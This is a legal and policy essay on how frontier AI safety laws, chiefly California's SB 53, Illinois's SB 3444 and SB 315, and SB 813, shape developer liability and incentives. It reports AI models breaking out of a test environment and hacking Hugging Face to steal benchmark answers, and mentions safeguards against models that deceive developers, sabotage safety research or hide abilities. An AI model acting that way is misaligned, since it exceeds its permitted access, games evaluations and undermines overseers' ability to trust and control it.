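The main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a safety protocol. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

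- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on its assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering
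- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

A framework that omitted one of these matters would violate the act, but the developer sets its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in September that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". According to the committee, the July 2025 version would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail". The committee also wanted yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their protocols. Legislators dropped both requirements before passing the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

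A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a new model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

The act bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Late in the process, legislators added an exemption to both bans for statements that are made in good faith and are "reasonable under the circumstances".

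SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following federal ones. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it follows that document, even if it reports only to the federal government. If it fails to follow the document, it violates the California act. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this option. The option covers only incident reporting, so following a federal safety standard would not excuse a developer from writing a framework and keeping to it.

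Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The cap applies to each violation, but the act doesn't define what counts as one violation or treat each day as a separate one. The penalty section also covers only large developers, so a smaller company that lied about its model would break the act but owe no civil penalty under it.

### Why this works like a safe harbor

SB 53 is not formally a safe harbor, because no provision shields a developer from liability on the ground that it followed its own framework. The act also expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so someone harmed by a model can still sue for negligence even if the developer fully followed its framework.

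Under the act itself, though, a developer that keeps modest promises is as safe from penalties as it would be in a safe harbor, because the act imposes no broader duty. The developer in the earlier example would have violated a law like SB 53 by skipping checks it had promised, but a rival that promised only the written test and then released an equally dangerous model would have complied. The July version at least required a developer to publish its reasoning if it released a model that would pose a catastrophic risk, but the enacted text does not.

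A legislature or an agency writes the conditions of an ordinary safe harbor. Here the company that benefits from low conditions writes them itself.

### One test result under two promises

Suppose two developers each run a trial with 60 untrained volunteers, randomly assigning 30 to work with the model and 30 to work without it. In both trials, 15 of the volunteers with the model write a plan for laboratory work that experts judge workable, compared with 6 of those without it. Both developers have measured an increase of 30 percentage points, from 20 to 50 percent.

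The first developer promises in its framework that, if the measured increase exceeds 20 points, it will not release the model until it has added safeguards and a repeat trial shows an increase of 20 points or less. The second developer has promised to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods and apply mitigations where warranted". Both developers add a filter that blocks some dangerous questions and release their models without another trial.

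| What the developer does | Under the specific promise | Under the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without a repeat trial | Violation | Probably no violation |
| Announces that the trial found no meaningful help for novices | Probably a false statement | Probably a false statement |
| Raises its limit to 35 points before release and publishes the change with its reasons | Probably no violation | No need to do this |

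To make a case against the first developer, the attorney general only has to compare its framework with the test result, and she needs no expert on how dangerous the model is. The second developer can reply that a volunteer trial was an appropriate method and that the filter was the mitigation it thought warranted. Although the two models are equally dangerous, only the first developer, which told the public more about its plans, has broken the law.

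Even the specific promise needs careful wording. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 7 to 53 points. If the framework had referred to the model's effect on novices instead of the measured increase, the developer could have argued that the true figure might be below 20.

A developer may also dispute which models a promise covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

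Because there is no minimum for what developers must promise, a higher penalty leads them to keep more of their promises but also to make fewer. In the earlier example, the volunteer trial cost $4 million, including the delay. If a repeat costs about the same, breaking the specific promise is cheaper than keeping it, since the penalty is at most $1 million. Gallagher criticizes the cap for a similar reason, pointing to OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A $50 million penalty would probably make the first developer repeat the trial, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to adopt the second developer's wording at its next yearly review.

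### Promising less and changing the promise

Anthropic keeps two safety documents with different legal roles. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not meet certain safety requirements. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to outline how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said a separate Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's commitment to pause.

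Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and objects that it attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the framework explains the company's "approach to mitigations", which is roughly what the statute requires. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the act did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment or require it to publish a justification.

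The act's ban on misleading statements still applies to voluntary policies, because it covers anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk, in any document. A company could therefore face a penalty for claiming to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it, but not for openly abandoning it.

There are good arguments for promising less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, though it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Strict promises can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, as Gallagher reports. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. But if crossing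 a threshold means stopping work while competitors continue, a company has a strong motive to find that its model is just below it.

A developer can amend a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, but doesn't require advance notice or set a standard for the justification. A developer might therefore raise its limit on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new limit four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that a developer must follow the framework it has published, so the old limit still applied on Tuesday. That seems the better reading, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which rules were in force. Under either reading, an amendment would not excuse an earlier breach.

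### What publication can still do

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a weak protocol embarrasses its developer once it is public. Anthropic argues that the law ensures developers cannot quietly abandon their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. Outside groups compare developers' protocols. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework but asked the company to restore its commitment to pause and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. The Midas Project tracks changes to developers' policies and alleged violations of them.

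This pressure works best on companies that want a reputation for safety. It is weaker on a developer that promises little, because critics have few commitments to hold it to. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details, although they must describe what they removed and why.

Customers and insurers may be more effective, since they can refuse to do business. A customer such as a bank could write parts of a developer's framework into its contract, so that violating them would also breach the contract. An insurer could charge more if the framework set no limit on biological capabilities. Both would have to understand the documents well enough not to mistake a long protocol for a strong one, and an insurer that excluded catastrophic losses from its policy would have little reason to try.

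A developer's published protocol can also be used as evidence against it. If the framework lists biological misuse as a risk and someone later uses the model to make a weapon, the developer will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A promise to run a volunteer trial suggests that the developer thought the trial useful and affordable. American courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they generally do not treat breaking those rules as conclusive, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. AI developers may be discouraged from setting high standards for the same reason, since a lawyer who expects a jury to read the framework may advise the company to leave the trial out.

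According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This broader defense of letting developers set the rules is a good argument against putting test methods in a statute, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to promise almost nothing.

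### The first complaint under the act

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety protocol, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into levels of dangerous capability. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

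According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against models that deceive their developer, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required the safeguards only for models that could also operate independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown this ability, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

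Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the act requires developers only to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could not take the allegation to court itself.

If such a case did reach a court, the judge could read an unclear promise in a safety framework against the developer, just as courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 gives some support for this by providing that courts should construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. A developer could object that it is unfair to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule, but this objection is weak when the company wrote the rule and could have clarified it before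 release. This approach would discourage vague wording, though some companies might respond by deleting the promise.

### What good faith has to mean

The good-faith exception would not fully protect a developer in OpenAI's position, because it covers statements and not conduct. If a court decided that the framework had required the safeguards, an honest and reasonable misreading could excuse the company's public statement that it had complied, but not its failure to install the safeguards. The court could still reduce the penalty because of the misreading.

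To mean anything, the exception must first require that the developer believed the statement when it made it. In the volunteer trial example, a spokesperson who didn't know about the 30-point increase might honestly announce that the model gave novices no meaningful help. If the researchers who ran the trial knew, the company should not be able to rely on her ignorance. Otherwise, it could protect itself by keeping bad results from whoever writes its public statements.

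The text requires the statement to be reasonable as well as honestly believed. An executive may sincerely think that a model is safe without having read the test results. A frontier developer's circumstances include its expertise and its access to the model, so a court should expect it to have looked at the evidence it already had. The statement could still have been reasonable even if it proved wrong, for example if the trial had shown no difference between the two groups and a better test later found one.

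A court also needs records from before the statement, because a company accused of lying can always construct a reason for what it said. The records should show what evidence the company considered, who disagreed and why it reached its conclusion. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but unlike SB 1047, it contains no general duty to keep test records. A developer that wants to use the exception would be wise to keep test records anyway, since it will probably bear the burden of proof.

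The same ideas can give some force to a vague promise. A developer that undertakes to apply mitigations "where warranted" has at least promised to decide honestly whether they are warranted. If its safety team recommended delaying a release and its executives overruled the team without giving a reason, the attorney general could argue that the company had not implemented its framework at all. That argument would be much weaker if the executives had recorded a plausible reason at the time. Because good faith depends on how the developer reached its decision, a developer can act in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

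### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The enacted law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, or fits another narrow category such as harm from a catastrophic risk. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered a loss of control that damaged property or financial interests.

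However, a developer can violate its framework without having a reportable incident. OpenAI's framework promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026) reports that several safety advocates thought the attack showed its models had reached that level. But the threshold referred to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws in this attack might not qualify. Nolan's article also called the framework voluntary, whereas her February report had treated its commitments as legally binding under SB 53.

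OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and began rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

The attorney general's office had already planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*) when it opened a formal investigation of the attack. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with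 California law.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. The claims include public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal ground for stopping conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, including its safety.

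As of early December 2026, no court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. Because the act preserves other laws, the court hearing the nuisance claim can consider whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonably dangerous, even if its framework allowed it. If California had made compliance with a published framework a defense to every state claim, OpenAI could have tried to end the case by showing that it had followed its framework.

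## Immunity from damages in exchange for safety duties

An Illinois bill would have given developers a defense of this kind against claims for the largest harms. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on February 4. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at the time of release that summarized its test results and what it had done about the risks.

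A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The immunity therefore did not cover a cyberattack of any size that a person directed with a model's help.

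Because the immunity began at these thresholds, a developer could owe more for a smaller disaster. If a careless release led to a poison gas attack, the injured could sue for negligence if there were 90 of them but not if there were 120. A developer facing a claim for $900 million in property damage would have had a reason to prove that its model caused another $100 million, because the total would then reach the threshold for immunity.

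PPC Land (2026) reported that victims would have had to prove intent or recklessness, while Tech Newsday reported that the company would have had to disprove them. The text does not assign the burden of proof, but courts ordinarily place it on the party claiming immunity.

### What a developer had to do

The protocol had to contain a "high-level summary" of seven matters, including tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. For each threshold, the developer had to give only an illustrative summary of actions it "may take", so it could easily adhere to its protocol by promising nothing definite. The developer also had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could comply by saying it would use none. SB 53 gives developers similar freedom, but following a weak framework under that law does not stop victims from suing.

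The bill required adherence only "prior to the release". A developer could have promised to monitor its model for misuse, stopped monitoring a month after release and kept the immunity, unless a court found that stopping was reckless.

Developers could redact the protocol and the report to protect model security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require them to describe what they had removed or to keep the full versions. An injured person might have had to sue to find out what the developer had promised.

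Neither publishing condition applied if the developer did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model's capabilities or risks and those of a model it had already evaluated. This spared companies a new report for every minor update. Because the comparison had to be with an evaluated model, a developer could not have used the exception to move far from its last evaluated model through a series of small updates. But the earlier model did not have to be safe, so if its evaluation had found a serious danger, a new model with the same danger needed no report.

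A developer with a protocol broadly like the one in the bill could also count as compliant by agreeing to be bound by the EU code of practice. It could instead sign an agreement to give a U.S. federal agency access to its models, help the agency evaluate them and let the government release information about models already on the market.

A developer could have qualified for immunity by agreeing to follow the EU code, even if it then ignored the code, and federal evaluators could have found a serious danger without affecting the immunity. The leading companies would also have had little new to do, since most had already signed the EU code. OpenAI wrote in a June 2026 proposal for federal law that frontier developers already worked with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations before release (reproduced with a commentary in Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier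 AI*).

Another clause treated a developer as compliant if it followed a substantially similar law in another state. A company that followed a modest framework in California might therefore have claimed immunity in Illinois, even though California's act preserves victims' claims.

### What victims would have lost

The immunity extended beyond negligence and would also have blocked claims that the model was a defective product. The bill offered no substitute for the blocked claims. A developer that published no protocol would have lost only the immunity, without breaking any rule. The only violation the bill named was giving the attorney general a false or misleading certificate about a federal agreement, and it set no penalty for doing so.

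Suppose a customer of the developer in the earlier example uses the developer's model to make a biological weapon that seriously injures 300 people. SB 3444 would not have stopped the victims from suing the developer, because it had skipped a trial that its protocol promised. But a rival that promised only the written test, completed it and released an equally dangerous model would have been immune unless it was reckless.

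A defendant is usually reckless only if it knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it. A developer that runs the volunteer trial, sees the volunteers succeed and releases the model anyway may well be reckless. A developer that never runs the trial may not know enough about the risk to be reckless. Ignorance is a weak defense in a negligence case, because the court also considers what the developer should have found out. SB 3444 would have made ignorance a good defense, and so discouraged developers from running the most informative tests.

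The bill's immunity would have had less effect outside Illinois, because victims elsewhere could often have sued under their own states' laws. After a pandemic, Illinois residents would therefore have been the most likely to go without compensation. The whole act, including the immunity, would also have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

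OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. PPC Land reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in favor and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Niedermeyer's argument supports the clauses that let a developer follow one set of rules in several places, but not immunity, because states can adopt identical duties without changing liability for damages. New York largely did this when it rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law.

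OpenAI took a different position in its June proposal, which stated that liability frameworks "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The company could reply that SB 3444 was not a blanket safe harbor, since it had conditions and excluded reckless conduct. Khan calls the proposal's wording "a stance rather than a standard". The proposal did not specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would protect a developer completely or only count as evidence in its favor.

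Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project gave the bill a slim chance of passing and cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By his description, the poll question did not mention the bill's conditions for immunity, so the result is weaker evidence about this bill. Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The bill faced a committee deadline of April 24, and no later action on it is known. Illinois did enact a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

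### Immunity when a professional uses the model

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower immunity in Congress in 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would shield developers from many civil suits if they met certain disclosure requirements, NBC News reported. The bill was meant for cases in which professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use AI in their work. Developers would have to publish technical documentation and describe the product's known limitations, and reckless developers would get no protection.

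Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed by a faulty AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor who relied on it. The doctor has a license to protect and usually has malpractice insurance. The doctor can also check the diagnosis, and the disclosures the Act requires should help. So the Act would move responsibility to someone who can prevent the harm and pay for it.

This reasoning fails for the harms SB 3444 covers. A terrorist who makes a weapon with a model's help will not check the model's answers for safety and cannot compensate hundreds of victims. If a model acts on its own, there may be no user to sue. Public disclosure does not solve either problem.

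### The federal dispute of 2026

In September 2026, a related dispute began in Washington, though the two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of liability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. He acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

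Antitrust law was the obstacle to a pause. Lawfare explains that courts might condemn one that looks like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market. Amodei's plan therefore included "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Some senators also sought an antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

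Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the labs were asking for "a liability exemption" and that Congress should refuse. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold creators liable for what they built. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he later told CNBC that the government would not accept liability from companies whose own staff spoke of a 10 percent chance of extinction.

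An antitrust waiver would stop enforcers, customers and rivals from suing over reduced competition. It would not grant the kind of exemption Bessent described, because a hospital that lost patients because of a rogue model could still sue. Bessent's complaint would have described SB 3444 more fairly, a bill OpenAI had supported five months earlier.

His example also shows the limits of his argument. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the prospect of damages gives a developer no additional reason to prevent extinction. Lawsuits give a developer more reason to prevent harms it could afford to pay for.

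Refusing an exemption also preserves only existing liability. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether a victim should blame the company that built the model or the business that used it. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with no one legally responsible. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) expects conflicts over who would pay. The administration's main safeguard for preventing harm was a set of commitments that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29. President Trump called them "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

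Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, did not settle the question. The accounts by Hashim and by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe provisions on evaluators, orders to block models and the replacement of state laws, but neither describes any immunity from damages. The draft could still affect damages suits indirectly, because it would displace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and victims can use a developer's breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft and could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves claims for damages. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for federal legislation, which included risk assessments, auditing and speed limits on AI that improves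 itself, but not liability.

In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin sought to expand liability by introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue over defective design or a failure to warn.

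At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and other targets, Hawley argued that a company that makes a product "in a reckless kind of way" should answer for the damage. Taken literally, that standard would let a merely careless developer pay nothing, as SB 3444 would. The bill he then introduced with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy is stricter. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Because of the words "should have known", a developer could not escape liability by failing to test whether its agent could hack.

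Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently considers safety duties and broad liability compatible. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan's draft appeared.

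### Strict liability with no credit for compliance

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, takes nearly the opposite approach to SB 3444. It sets similar thresholds, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, but makes the developer pay when harm reaches them. It also adds up deaths and injuries from one developer's models over any 12-month period, so a series of smaller accidents can qualify.

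Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, for example because one had fine-tuned another's model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost. Businesses that only used the model would be exempt under the act, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years.

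The bill contains no defense for a developer that followed a standard, a protocol or even another safety law. Precautions could still benefit such a developer, but only by preventing a catastrophe and the claims that would follow.

Strict liability could also make developers more candid, because victims would not need to use a developer's protocol as evidence against it. The benefit would be limited, though, because the model bill lets victims sue for negligence as well.

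### Comparing the incentives

The earlier economic example shows how the rules affect care. Suppose the developer can pay the full $10 billion cost of the catastrophe, and courts would find it negligent with the same probabilities as in the penalty cases. Preparing the documents for an immunity like SB 3444's costs $5 million. A court would consider it reckless to spend nothing on care, but only careless to spend $10 million. The table gives the developer's expected cost, including care, in millions of dollars.

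| Spending on care | Negligence | Immunity | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 52 | 15 | 80 |
| 30 | 36 | 35 | 60 |
| 60 | 60.2 | 65 | 70 |

Under either negligence or strict liability, the developer spends 30, the best level. With the immunity, it spends only 10, which lowers its own cost from 36 to 15 but raises expected harm from 30 to 70.

Immunity compares better with liability if the company would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion. Under negligence, its expected cost is 18 if it spends nothing on care and 18.4 if it spends 10, so it spends nothing. It also spends nothing under strict liability, where the costs are 20 and 24. With the immunity, it can spend 10 on care and 5 on documents, a total of 15, and owe nothing further, so it takes some care. A conditional immunity can therefore improve on liability that a company could not pay in full.

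That argument is serious for small developers but weak for SB 3444. The bill's immunity started at $1 billion in property damage, an amount the largest developers could afford to pay, so it would have removed the threat of damages even where that threat still worked. The result for the poorer company also depends on courts treating a complete lack of care as reckless, which they may not do if the company never looked for the danger.

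California and New York penalize companies that do not publish their safety plans. Defenders of immunity can also argue that it persuades companies to publish these plans, but Illinois would have given up its residents' claims for damages in exchange for information that developers already had to publish elsewhere.

A better argument is that liability can keep useful models off the market. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million before the costs in the table and provide $200 million in benefits to other people. Under strict liability, the developer's cost is at least $60 million, so it withholds the model, although the total benefit far exceeds the total cost. Under negligence, its cost is $36 million, and it releases the model with the best level of care. Under immunity, it also releases the model, but with less care. In this case, the argument supports ordinary negligence over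 both strict liability and immunity.

Negligence does worse than strict liability if the model would earn $40 million and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer releases the model because its own cost is only $36 million, even though care and expected harm total $60 million. Strict liability would prevent the release by making the developer bear the full $60 million. Which rule is better depends partly on how much of a model's value goes to people other than its developer, and that share may be large for general-purpose models.

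Strict liability's greater weakness is that it depends on the developer's ability to pay. In the example, the company chooses the best level of care only if it could pay at least $5 billion of the $10 billion in harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested to Politico that companies should have to carry insurance, which would also push insurers to estimate the risks. Charging less for safer models would restore some of the missing incentive, but insurers would first need a way to tell which models are safer, and none has data on AI catastrophes.

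The nuclear industry offers a precedent for limiting what a company must pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act, large nuclear companies fund insurance pools that pay once a plant's own insurance runs out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million for claims and litigation, according to PPC Land. Weil objects to copying only the financial half of this system. The government also licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and scientists broadly agree on what makes them safe. He told Politico that covering the largest losses from AI without comparable regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". SB 3444 had the same defect, because a developer could earn immunity without anyone checking whether its model was safe.

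## Approval by an independent verifier

In 2025, California legislators considered SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. It would have offered protection from claims for damages only if an outside body had certified the AI model or application that caused the injury.

### California's certificates

The certifiers would have been private organizations approved by the state attorney general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, describes the proposed approval process. An applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit models and deal with dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, and which changes to a model would require a new certificate. The attorney general had to judge the plan but could not alter it. Approval lasted three years, though the attorney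 general could revoke it earlier if, for example, the certifier's methods became obsolete or a certified model caused significant harm.

Under the March 26, 2025 version, a certificate in force at the time of an injury was an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A defendant had to prove only that the certificate existed, not that it had acted with care, so the defense worked like a safe harbor. Businesses that used a certified model could also rely on the defense. The defense did not cover civil penalties.

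Dean Ball argued for this kind of system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, the government would license private bodies, and developers that chose to submit to one would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Ball argues that courts are poorly placed to decide how much care a frontier developer should take. Specialist bodies could write detailed standards and revise them as the technology changed, and competition would encourage them to find better methods. The protection from lawsuits would persuade developers to join. SB 813 offered broader protection than Ball proposed, covering more than misuse by customers.

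The committee welcomed expert review but objected to the legal protection the bill attached to it. Under the bill, a company could notice serious faults in a certified self-driving system, put its cars on the road anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. A company would also have had a reason not to look for faults, as under Illinois's SB 3444. The committee expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. This answers Ball's point about competition well, because a developer that mainly wants protection from lawsuits will look for the easiest certificate that provides it. Ball relies on the government to withdraw licenses from lax certifiers, but the committee doubted that the attorney general could monitor them closely enough.

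McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used due care. The other side could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The change also removed protection for businesses that used the model.

The original bill would have protected certified developers however careless they were, but the amendment removed nearly all of the reward for certification. In a negligence case, the injured person already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence would have defeated the presumption. The presumption also would not have helped against a claim that the model was a defective product, if that claim did not depend on the developer's care. A certificate might have impressed a jury, but the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that companies could already use compliance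 with good standards as evidence. SB 813 is not known to have become law.

### Following the protocol or having a good one

A law can require outside review without rewarding developers for accepting it. The Illinois General Assembly took this approach in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Like California's SB 53, it requires them to publish a safety protocol. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main addition as a yearly audit of the developer's compliance by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright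 Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Such an audit would probably have exposed the skipped tests in the earlier example even if no employee had reported them. It could also settle disputes over vague wording sooner. An auditor of OpenAI would have had to decide whether the company's framework required special safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, instead of leaving the question to a watchdog group.

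But a developer that had promised only the written test would still pass the audit. Audits also make broken promises easier to detect, which gives developers another reason to promise little. An auditor can prevent this only if it is also allowed to judge whether the protocol is good enough.

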